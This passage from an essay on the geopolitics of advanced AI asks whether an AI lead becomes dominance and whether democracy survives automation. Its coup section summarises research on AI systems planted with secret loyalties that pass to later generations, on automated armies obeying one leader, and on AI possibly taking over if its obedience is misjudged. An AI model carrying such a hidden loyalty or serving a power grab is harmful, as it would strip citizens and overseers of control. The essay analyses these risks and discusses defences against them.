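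Planning and autocracy are separate, since a democracy could use an AI planner and an autocracy could leave most decisions to markets. Better planning would take away one of the old advantages of Western economies, but it wouldn't give citizens a way to remove a ruler who planned for the wrong things.

### Which system would last longer?

In a July 2026 analysis, RAND, an American research organisation, argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is somewhat better at withstanding and recovering from accidents. This matters most if AI failures spread through power grids, supply chains and the job market. The outcome of a long stalemate might then depend more on how well each country copes with these failures than on which one built the best model.

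Democracies have one clear advantage: they can replace a failed government without replacing the system. American voters removed Herbert Hoover during the Great Depression and kept the constitution. The Soviet Union held its first competitive national elections in 1989 and collapsed less than three years later. An autocracy, however, can force people to accept hardship for longer.

China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely and are trying to avoid the same mistakes, so China would probably be a more durable rival than the Soviet Union was. A democracy would have the better chance of lasting longer if AI still depended heavily on inventive people and honest reports. If AI depended on neither, we could learn little from the Cold War about who would win.

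## Does a lead in AI become dominance?

A stalemate lasts only while neither power can turn a lead in AI into dominance. A leader could do this if its lead grew until its rivals no longer mattered, or if it used the lead before they caught up. People who expect dominance usually have one of three routes in mind: AI that speeds up AI research, an attack that disarms everyone else, or economic growth fast enough to outproduce the rest of the world.

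### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei thinks a leader might keep pulling further ahead because each generation of AI can help build the next. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows roughly 25-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast as the human total. At that rate, if humans now do 100 units of research and AI does 1, AI will do 25 next year and 625 the year after. The world's research effort will then have risen about sevenfold, with nearly all of the rise in the second year.

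MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields where researchers can reason or simulate, such as mathematics, and less where they have to wait for experiments, such as drug development. AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers have to test new training methods on chips, so a country with more chips can test more ideas.

Faster progress would not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start. If China reached the same point seven months after the United States and sped up in the same way, it would still be seven months behind, but a seven-month lead would be a much bigger advantage than it is now.

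### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. With a four-month lead and a four-month doubling time, the leader is twice as capable. If capability came to double every month, the same lead would make the leader 2⁴, or 16, times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
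|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

The ratio can also shrink. If the easy discoveries ran out and capability went back to doubling once a year, a leader seven months ahead would drop from 128 times the follower's capability to 1.5 times. Its short period of great superiority would matter only if it could do something lasting in that time.

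### Why the ratio is not the same as power

The formula treats capability as something that can double, but it is hard to say what doubling means. One possible measure is effective training compute, which counts both the computation used to train a model and the gains from better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse put its growth at more than tenfold a year, or thirtyfold with improvements that developers make after the main training. At those rates, a seven-month lead is a ratio of about 4 or 7. But Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of tests has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. On that scale, a seven-month lead is about 8 points, far short of a doubling when the best model in the spring of 2026 scored about 159.

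The same gap between two models can also be decisive at one task and trivial at another. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By CAISI's overall rating, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. On one mathematics exam, DeepSeek scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

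Power also requires things that thinking alone can't supply. Suppose one country has 16 times as much machine thinking as another but half as many factories. If each input can partly replace the other, and arms production is proportional to the square root of their product, the first country produces √(16 × 0.5), or about 2.8, times as many weapons as the second. If every weapon instead needs a fixed amount of factory time that more thinking can't reduce, the first country produces half as many as the second. Much of the disagreement about dominance is about which case is closer to the truth.

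### How large the gap is

Several groups have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. Some compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI makes both comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models' hacking skills, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a figure for the gap in late 2026.

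| Measured by | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models at hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, late 2026 | 6.5 |

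The choice of tests explains some of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, on tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones that outsiders could not have practised on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often access Chinese models through outside companies that may run them poorly.

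Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a much smaller difference, 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index. But a small percentage difference can mean a lead of many months. For example, an 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index is only 5 per cent of the top score.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. On AISI's tests, open-weight models have been catching up at hacking and were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. AISI warns that they may not match the large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat other open-weight models but was far behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the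 overall gap could grow to nine months as export controls and action against distillation take effect. All these figures exclude models that companies have not released, so the true American lead could be longer.

The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, but Chinese models are closer than that. Copying is part of the explanation, and another part is probably that several American companies divide the chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers.

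### A disabling attack

A state that could disarm its rivals would need to keep its lead only until the attack was over. The hard part would be destroying their nuclear weapons. If the leader had to destroy 100 missiles and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At least one missile would probably survive, and one could kill a million people. At 95 per cent per missile, the chance of complete success falls to 0.6 per cent.

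The main reason to take a cyberattack seriously is that one flaw in the system that controls the missiles might disable all of them at once, in which case this arithmetic would not apply. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system, so it would risk its cities on an untested plan. The defender could also prepare. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and a frightened government could let submarine captains fire on their own authority. These precautions would make an attack less tempting but an accidental war more likely.

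Present tests provide little evidence about whether AI could do this. In AISI's hardest published comparison, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Unlike a military command system, the network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A military system may also not be connected to the internet. A lead in hacking also fades as defenders find and repair flaws, which they can do with their own AI.

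Nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest much better than they protect it from falling behind. China could credibly threaten to retaliate if the United States tried to disarm it, but a threat to start a nuclear war over rapid American economic growth would be much harder to believe.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson examines this peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military responses.

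Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers by building computers and robots, and those workers would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson's argument depends on this assumption, but most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

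In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose the world is divided into two blocs that don't trade or share technology. One starts with an output of 60, growing at 6 per cent a year, and the other with an output of 40, growing at 4 per cent. Their outputs are 150 and 67 after 10 years, and 600 and 100 after 15. After 16 and a half years, the larger bloc produces 98 per cent of world output. The formula gives infinite output two months later, so real limits would stop the process at some point. Davidson's argument requires only that output eventually doubles every couple of years or faster for long enough.

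To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it grew alone, the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. (If American output rose eightfold and everyone else's stayed the same, the share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

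No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It might also withdraw from trade gradually, or use its strong position to get trade terms that kept it ahead.

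Physical growth would take time, however. Davidson guesses that factories, robots and other physical capital might double about once a year soon after AGI, though he now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. If a country started with a quarter of the world's capital and doubled it yearly while other countries' capital didn't grow, it would have only a third after seven months and would need about 19 months to reach half. A seven-month lead therefore wouldn't be enough by itself unless capital doubled much faster or the lead grew.

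Space could make an advantage permanent because it holds far more resources than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country with 90 per cent of the world's output might one day hit the limits of technology and stop growing, allowing others to catch up. They couldn't catch up if it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly all of those resources, since its rivals would see the danger and start claiming them too.

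### Copying and theft

Davidson thinks the best objection to his argument is that followers can often copy what a leader had to discover. This is partly how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more time to think, and that alone made similar models much easier to build. Followers can also buy a leader's robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

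American companies would also spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the most profitable use of American AI might be to guide German workers in building robots in German factories. Those robots, and the robots they went on to build, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

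A thief could erase a lead in models even faster. The weights of a large model, which are the numbers that training produces, fit on a few hard drives. But the thief would still need chips to run the model. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, China could match the quality of American AI by stealing a model, but could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

Copying may also get harder. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, since few humans would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is plausible for research secrets, but the leader would still have to either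 sell its products, which rivals could then try to copy, or forgo the sales.

### Using AI across an economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries. He doubts that inventing a technology first matters as much as people think. Spreading one depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. Germany was ahead in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by using machine tools and interchangeable parts almost everywhere. In the 1980s Japan took much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States gained more from computers because more of its economy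 used them.

New technologies spread slowly through an economy. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900 and still only about half in 1920, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. If AI spreads at anything like this speed, a lead of seven months matters little.

Chinese policy seems to follow Ding's advice. The government promotes AI throughout the economy partly to move away from low-cost exports, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke explain in The Wire China. Alexander describes a Chinese plan to stay a year or two behind the United States in models, spend about ten years catching up in chips, and put AI into robots, drones and factories sooner than the Americans do. China has the industrial capacity for this. It makes nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, against about 17 per cent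 for the United States, and generates more than twice as much electricity.

A country can plan to adopt AI and still use it poorly. Qian complains that people who fear a Chinese victory confuse China's ambitions with its achievements. Ding has found China much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, though that understates how much people use Chinese models, since many are free.

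The larger doubt about Ding's argument is that AI may not spread the way electricity did. An advanced AI system might redesign a factory around itself and train the workers, which an electric motor couldn't do, and it could start in thousands of factories on the same day. Machines would still take time to build, and people would still have to agree to the changes. Ding's history is a good guide to the spread of AI that helps workers, but not of AI that replaces nearly all of them.

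### Which assumptions decide the matter

A lead in AI can become dominance only if AI progress becomes much faster, because at today's pace a seven-month lead is too small an advantage. The leader must also stop others from copying what it learns. It must then get around two obstacles, slow manufacturing and rivals' missiles that would survive a first strike, or stay ahead until they no longer matter. Its rivals must also fail to intervene in time.

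One person might give the speed-up a 50 per cent chance, the leader a 40 per cent chance of preventing copying if the speed-up happens, and the leader a 50 per cent chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles. That makes d, the chance that a lead becomes dominance, 10 per cent. Another person might choose 90, 80 and 80 per cent, which makes d 58 per cent. With the other numbers from the opening section, the direct effect of a democracy leading is 0.021g for the first person and 0.12g for the second.

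The record since 2023 favours the lower figure on copying. Although American companies have had far more chips throughout, Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch AI's index. But the record can't show how fast progress will be once AI does most of the research, which is the assumption that matters most. If capability doubled every month, even the shortest gap Epoch AI has measured, four months, would be a sixteenfold difference.

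Political systems also affect d, and the formula ignores this. Davidson thinks American companies would compete to sell their technology abroad, and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer for supremacy. He sees two likely ways the United States might still pursue it. The country could join its allies in trying to outgrow autocracies, or a small group could seize power at home and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block the sales. In the second case, the United States would dominate the world because it had stopped being a democracy.

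## Does democracy survive automation in the leading state?

Anyone trying to seize power in the United States today would need the help of many soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and of the workers whose taxes pay them. Most would refuse, but their help would be unnecessary if AI systems could do their jobs. So the chance that a leading democracy stays democratic (s in the formula) depends partly on how much democracy relies on governments needing their citizens.

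### Why rulers spend money on their people

Selectorate theory is a deliberately cynical explanation of why governments look after anyone. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which assumes that all rulers mainly want to stay in power. To do that, a ruler must keep the support of a group called the winning coalition. A military dictator might need the support of a few generals and police chiefs, while a president needs enough voters to win the next election.

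Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units of money to spend. He can give 100 to each member of a winning coalition of 10, but only 1 to each member of a coalition of 1,000. He could instead spend all the money on clean water, which would be worth 5 to every person in the country. The coalition of 10 would rather have the cash, but the coalition of 1,000 would rather have the water, so a ruler with the larger coalition provides clean water even if he is just as selfish.

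Members of a small coalition are also easier to keep loyal. Suppose a ruler picks 10 supporters from 1,000 candidates. If one of them helps a rival take power, and the rival then chooses freely, the defector has about a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. He will therefore stay loyal for much less than the 100 the ruler could pay him, and the ruler can keep the rest. If the ruler needs 500 supporters out of 1,000, a defector has an even chance of a place, so the ruler has to offer him more.

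The book reports that countries with larger coalitions do better on health, schooling and growth. Clarke and Stone (2008) reanalysed the data in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* and found that much of this evidence disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The theory is therefore better as a description of rulers' incentives than as an empirical law.

Automation would let a ruler stay in power with the support of fewer people. A general with a human army has to keep at least his officers content. A ruler whose soldiers and police were all machines that obeyed him might need only a few technicians, and eventually nobody. He could still choose to provide public services such as clean water, but he would no longer lose power if he didn't.

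### Why elites gave people the vote

Selectorate theory doesn't explain why the rich and powerful ever agreed to share power with everyone else. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites often did so to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" (quoted from Acemoglu and Robinson in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?*, 2026).

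The poor had good reason to distrust an offer of money in place of the vote, because the rich could stop paying once the threat of revolt had passed. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with two classes in place of two states. Suppose the poor are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten. The rich might hand over 20 units in that year, but they have no reason to pay in the other nine, so the poor average 2 a year. If a revolt would bring them 8 a year after all the damage, they will reject the money and revolt. The vote might let them tax the rich for 10 units every year. The poor prefer that to a revolt, and the rich prefer it to losing everything.

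Industrialization made democracy easier for property owners to accept. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) argues that landowners had much to fear from voters, who could divide up their estates. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from the schools that voters wanted, because they needed educated workers. Crowded cities and mass armies made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore.

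Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. If it were, countries where more people own guns should be more democratic, and they generally aren't. Libya had about 15 guns per 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, yet the rebels needed NATO's air power to overthrow him. But gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because strikers can shut down a railway without guns.

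Von Knebel puts more weight on foreign wars. Governments that needed millions of willing soldiers, and taxes to pay for them, often gave people the vote in return. European countries passed many of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Employers' need for educated workers also helped expand the vote. Neither side of this disagreement offers much reassurance about AI, because automation could make revolts, conscripts and educated workers unimportant all at once.

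### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already get most of their money from sources like oil, which require little work from their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use them as a preview of what AI might do. A government that depends on taxes has reason to build schools and roads, because better-educated and better-connected people earn more and pay more tax. Oil money weakens that reason, because it depends on exporting the oil rather than on what citizens earn. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the poor results that often follow.

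Oil doesn't always make rulers neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

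Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the threats each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos came to power in Oman during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had to win people over. Oman is a less hopeful example than it seems, since the sultan was generous partly because his subjects could fight him. They would have had much less chance against an automated army.

Researchers still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over more than a century and found no such general tendency. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. On that view, oil money harms accountability when the ruler controls it. Income from AI may also harm accountability when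 the ruler controls it.

In a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracy beforehand did not. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, has put its oil money into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The United States was also a democracy long before it developed AI, so Norway is a more natural comparison for it than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, build and serve in the army. No old democracy has yet had a government that needs its people for almost nothing, so we don't know whether one would survive.

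### A state that no longer needs its people

Garfinkel thinks automation would hurt democracy partly because the rich would have less to fear from ordinary people, who could no longer strike, refuse conscription or overwhelm automated police. Elections would also threaten the rich more. Most people would live on welfare payments and a few on investments, so voters would have strong reasons to demand a much larger share of the wealth. The rich couldn't claim to have earned that wealth by working, and taking it from them would do little harm to production. He suggests that we may live in a short period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy.

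Garfinkel also points out that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about 200 of them. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed. Europeans took up witch-hunting on a large scale in the sixteenth century and had nearly stopped by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel puts the chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now at about four in five, if people and states still exist. One reader objected that nobody had counted how many two-century trends lasted. Christianity, Islam, and states themselves have spread for far longer without reversing. Garfinkel agreed that such a count would be useful.

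Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to educate his people, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's, the government would lose much of its financial interest in its citizens' success.

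In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. Companies replace their staff because their competitors have. The government collects more tax from AI companies and less from wages, so it listens more to the companies. People spend more of their time with news and entertainment that AI systems produce, and their political opinions shift as they do. Each change makes the next one easier, and no single step looks like the end of democracy. Elections might continue for decades while having less and less influence on what the government does.

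A gradual loss of democratic control is harder to guard against than a plot, because there are no conspirators to arrest. It is also harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the pressures could add up, but they can't show how strong those pressures would be or when voters would notice and push back.

### Votes, shares and personal AI

Voters could push back as long as their votes counted. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet the US government spends about a fifth of its budget on Social Security, the public pension scheme. Politicians are afraid to cut it because older Americans vote in large numbers. If automation left nearly everyone in effect retired, voters could choose to fund generous pensions from the profits of AI.

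Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power after they stop being useful. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials count the votes and carry out the result. If a president ignored an election in a fully automated country, voters could not pressure him by striking, and who held power would depend on whether the machines that ran the government obeyed him or the winner.

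People could also live on what they own. About six in ten Americans hold some shares, but the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the total by value, so most families would get little if wages disappeared. A government could buy shares on everyone's behalf, much as Norway does. That would give people an income without a job, but it would not protect them from a ruler who controlled the courts and the police, because shareholders rely on those institutions to enforce their rights.

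Drago and Laine put much of their hope in developers building AI tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later giving everyone an AI system that serves only its user. A citizen's AI could read the whole national budget, spot an unlawful order or help thousands of people organise a protest. This would be valuable while courts and public criticism could still constrain the government. It would matter less if the government's AI systems were far more capable than anyone else's, or if an automated army let the government ignore courts and critics.

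### Coups with very few people

Votes, shares and personal AI all depend on somebody enforcing the law against the people in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to escape that enforcement. The report considers AI well beyond today's, able to outperform top human experts in areas such as military research, strategy and hacking, and describes three developments that would make a coup more likely.

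One threat to democracy is AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief, and a foreign crisis might persuade others to accept this without much testing. A second threat is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the public but will side with a particular person when it matters. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, especially once AI systems have replaced the researchers who might have noticed. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, until systems with that loyalty reached the armed forces. A third threat is exclusive access, where a few officials or executives have much better AI than everyone else, including the people who are supposed to oversee them.

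Safety measures can create exclusive access to AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. It gave access to selected partners, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first. This was a sensible precaution, but it let a private company decide who could defend themselves against a new danger.

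Established democracies have very few military coups, and Forethought thinks this is mostly because of what soldiers believe. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. A small group can succeed if it convinces everyone else that it already has. In the United States this works against plotters, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

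The protection therefore depends on what people think, and replacing the people removes it. A plotter would not need to replace all of them. Davidson thinks about a tenth of an automated force obeying the plotter might be enough, if the rest had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. He also distinguishes sharply between AI that helps soldiers and AI that replaces them, because a leader who gives his soldiers better tools still needs them to agree.

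American law may not prevent this. Davidson thinks the Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but its framers did not foresee an army of machines, and he can't find a line that plainly forbids one that obeys only the president. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defense secretary can change that policy, and the person exercising that judgment could be the president's own appointee.

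A president could also remove the limits on his power gradually, and even old democracies look less safe from this. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s and had become an autocracy by 2020. Its leaders still had to persuade judges, officers and officials to cooperate at each stage. Loyal AI systems could do much of these people's work without having to be persuaded. They could also let a government enforce every minor law against its opponents, which no government has had the staff to do.

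### How Forethought would prevent a coup

Forethought recommends that AI developers train their systems to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. Outside auditors should examine models for hidden aims, with access to the data and code that produced them. Governments should buy military AI from several companies and divide control of it, so that no one person commands enough of it to take over. They should also avoid putting all advanced AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce some other risk.

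A leader who wanted power would try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power if it were easy won't work for years to make it possible. Other powerful people would also have reasons to object, since they can't know in advance who would end up in control. This argument is reasonable, though it is strongest if the safeguards are in place before anyone has a large advantage.

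A rule that AI must obey the law is hard to write. If a president and the Supreme Court disagree about whether an order is legal, a military AI has to obey one of them or neither. A system that refuses orders too readily could fail in a real war, but it could help its commander stage a coup if it trusts him too readily. Human officers face the same problem, but there are thousands of them and they don't all decide alike, while a million copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

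Several plans for helping a democracy win the AI race would also make a coup there easier. Aschenbrenner's national project would give a handful of officials exclusive access to the best AI. Haste and fear of China would give a president reasons to deploy loyal machines before anyone had tested them properly. A longer lead might reduce the haste, but it would also leave fewer outsiders with AI good enough to check the leader's.

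Progress on control has a similar side effect. A president who knew that his AI systems might turn on him would be foolish to give them an army, but he would be more tempted to do so once everyone believed that researchers had solved that problem. Davidson notes that a coup could happen even without a solution, if the plotter wrongly thought his systems were obedient, and that this would prepare the way for them to take over. In the formula, work that raises k can lower s, which is one more reason not to treat the two as independent.

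### Are autocracies better placed?

In *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, a July 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson worries that red tape in democracies will drive AI and robotics companies to build in autocracies, where a ruler can approve a project overnight. He adds that people who want to seize power would meet less resistance there. He proposes making it easier to build in democracies and using export controls to keep the technology out of all non-democratic countries, not only China.

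He thinks democracies could also use AI to govern faster. Legislators often produce confused laws because each group insists on its own clause. AI negotiators acting for each group might find a deal that gave every group most of what it wanted, in hours instead of months. If that worked, democracies could match the speed of autocracies and keep their main advantage of not depending on one fallible person whom everybody is afraid to correct.

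AI may weaken that advantage. An autocrat can't think through every problem alone, but he could have thousands of AI advisers study each decision, and they would have no careers to protect. The interviewer objected that the autocrat would still be human and might ignore good advice. Davidson agreed and added that ten stubborn negotiators in a democracy could ignore it too.

AI could also free an autocrat from depending on his supporters, which matters at least as much for the long run. Chinese leaders still depend on the party, the army and millions of officials, and some autocracies have become democracies when such people changed sides. Replacing them with machines that never changed sides would prevent this. Automation could therefore lower a, the chance that a leading autocracy becomes a democracy, as well as s. If it cut a from 0.1 to zero and s from 0.6 to 0.4, s − a would fall from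 0.5 to 0.4, and the direct effect of having a democracy lead would fall from 0.0525g to 0.042g. If s fell to 0.2, the direct effect would be 0.021g. Which country leads would stop mattering only if automation damaged the democracy a good deal more than it entrenched the autocracy.

### Why the historical odds may mislead

Judging by the historical record, democracy is very unlikely to break down in a rich, long-established democracy like the United States. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) used historical data to estimate the risk of American democracy breaking down and found it extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that had failed. *Why Democracies Survive* found that from 1920 to 2019, countries where democracy weakened kept it more often than they lost it. Economic development helped most, and competition between parties helped even in poorer countries.

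Von Knebel cites a gloomier finding, that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start moving towards autocracy. The two results probably differ because researchers disagree about how far a democracy must decline before it counts as a case. Researchers who count only steep declines will find that most cases end in breakdown.

Small yearly risks also add up. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, its chance of lasting 100 years is 90 per cent. The historical estimates for the United States would support a value of s well above 0.6 if the leader had to stay democratic for only a few decades before its order became permanent.

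These estimates assume wealth will keep protecting democracy as it has before, but nobody is sure why it does. If people in rich countries are hard to rule by force because they are educated, organised and necessary to the economy, then a country that automated its economy could become much richer while losing that protection. Rich oil monarchies show that money alone isn't enough. But if wealth helps mainly because comfortable people have less to fight over, AI could make democracy safer. The two explanations are hard to separate using historical evidence because, outside the oil states, countries have nearly always become rich by making their people more productive.

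### The United States in 2026

American democracy is in worse condition to face this test than it was a few years ago. V-Dem, the democracy survey described in the opening section, no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. By its definitions, an electoral democracy still holds free and fair elections, but its courts and legislature limit the government less effectively than those of a liberal democracy. Forethought's safeguards rely on those limits. A president who wanted loyal AI systems throughout the government would need judges to permit it and Congress to fund it, or at least not to stop him.

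Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was an early test of one of those safeguards, the conditions a company puts on the government's use of its AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

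The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected officials, not a company's chief executive, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But the case also showed how weakly a contract can limit a government. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, although it said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Forethought wants the military to use several suppliers so that no single company can plant a secret loyalty, but having several suppliers also lets a government drop one that objects.

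The White House accord of September 2026 leaves checks on AI largely to the companies and the president. Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A good auditor might find a secret loyalty that a chief executive had planted in an AI system. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees it, which would leave that person badly placed to stop him from misusing AI.

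State laws have more force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn about grave dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The president opposes separate state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he can't repeal them himself. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a plan to suspend them. Both states were able to act against the president's wishes, which a governor in an autocracy could not do.

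These laws could help expose an AI company that was secretly building up dangerous power. They do little to constrain a president, because states can regulate companies in their jurisdiction, but only Congress and the federal courts can tell the federal government whom its soldiers, human or automated, should obey.

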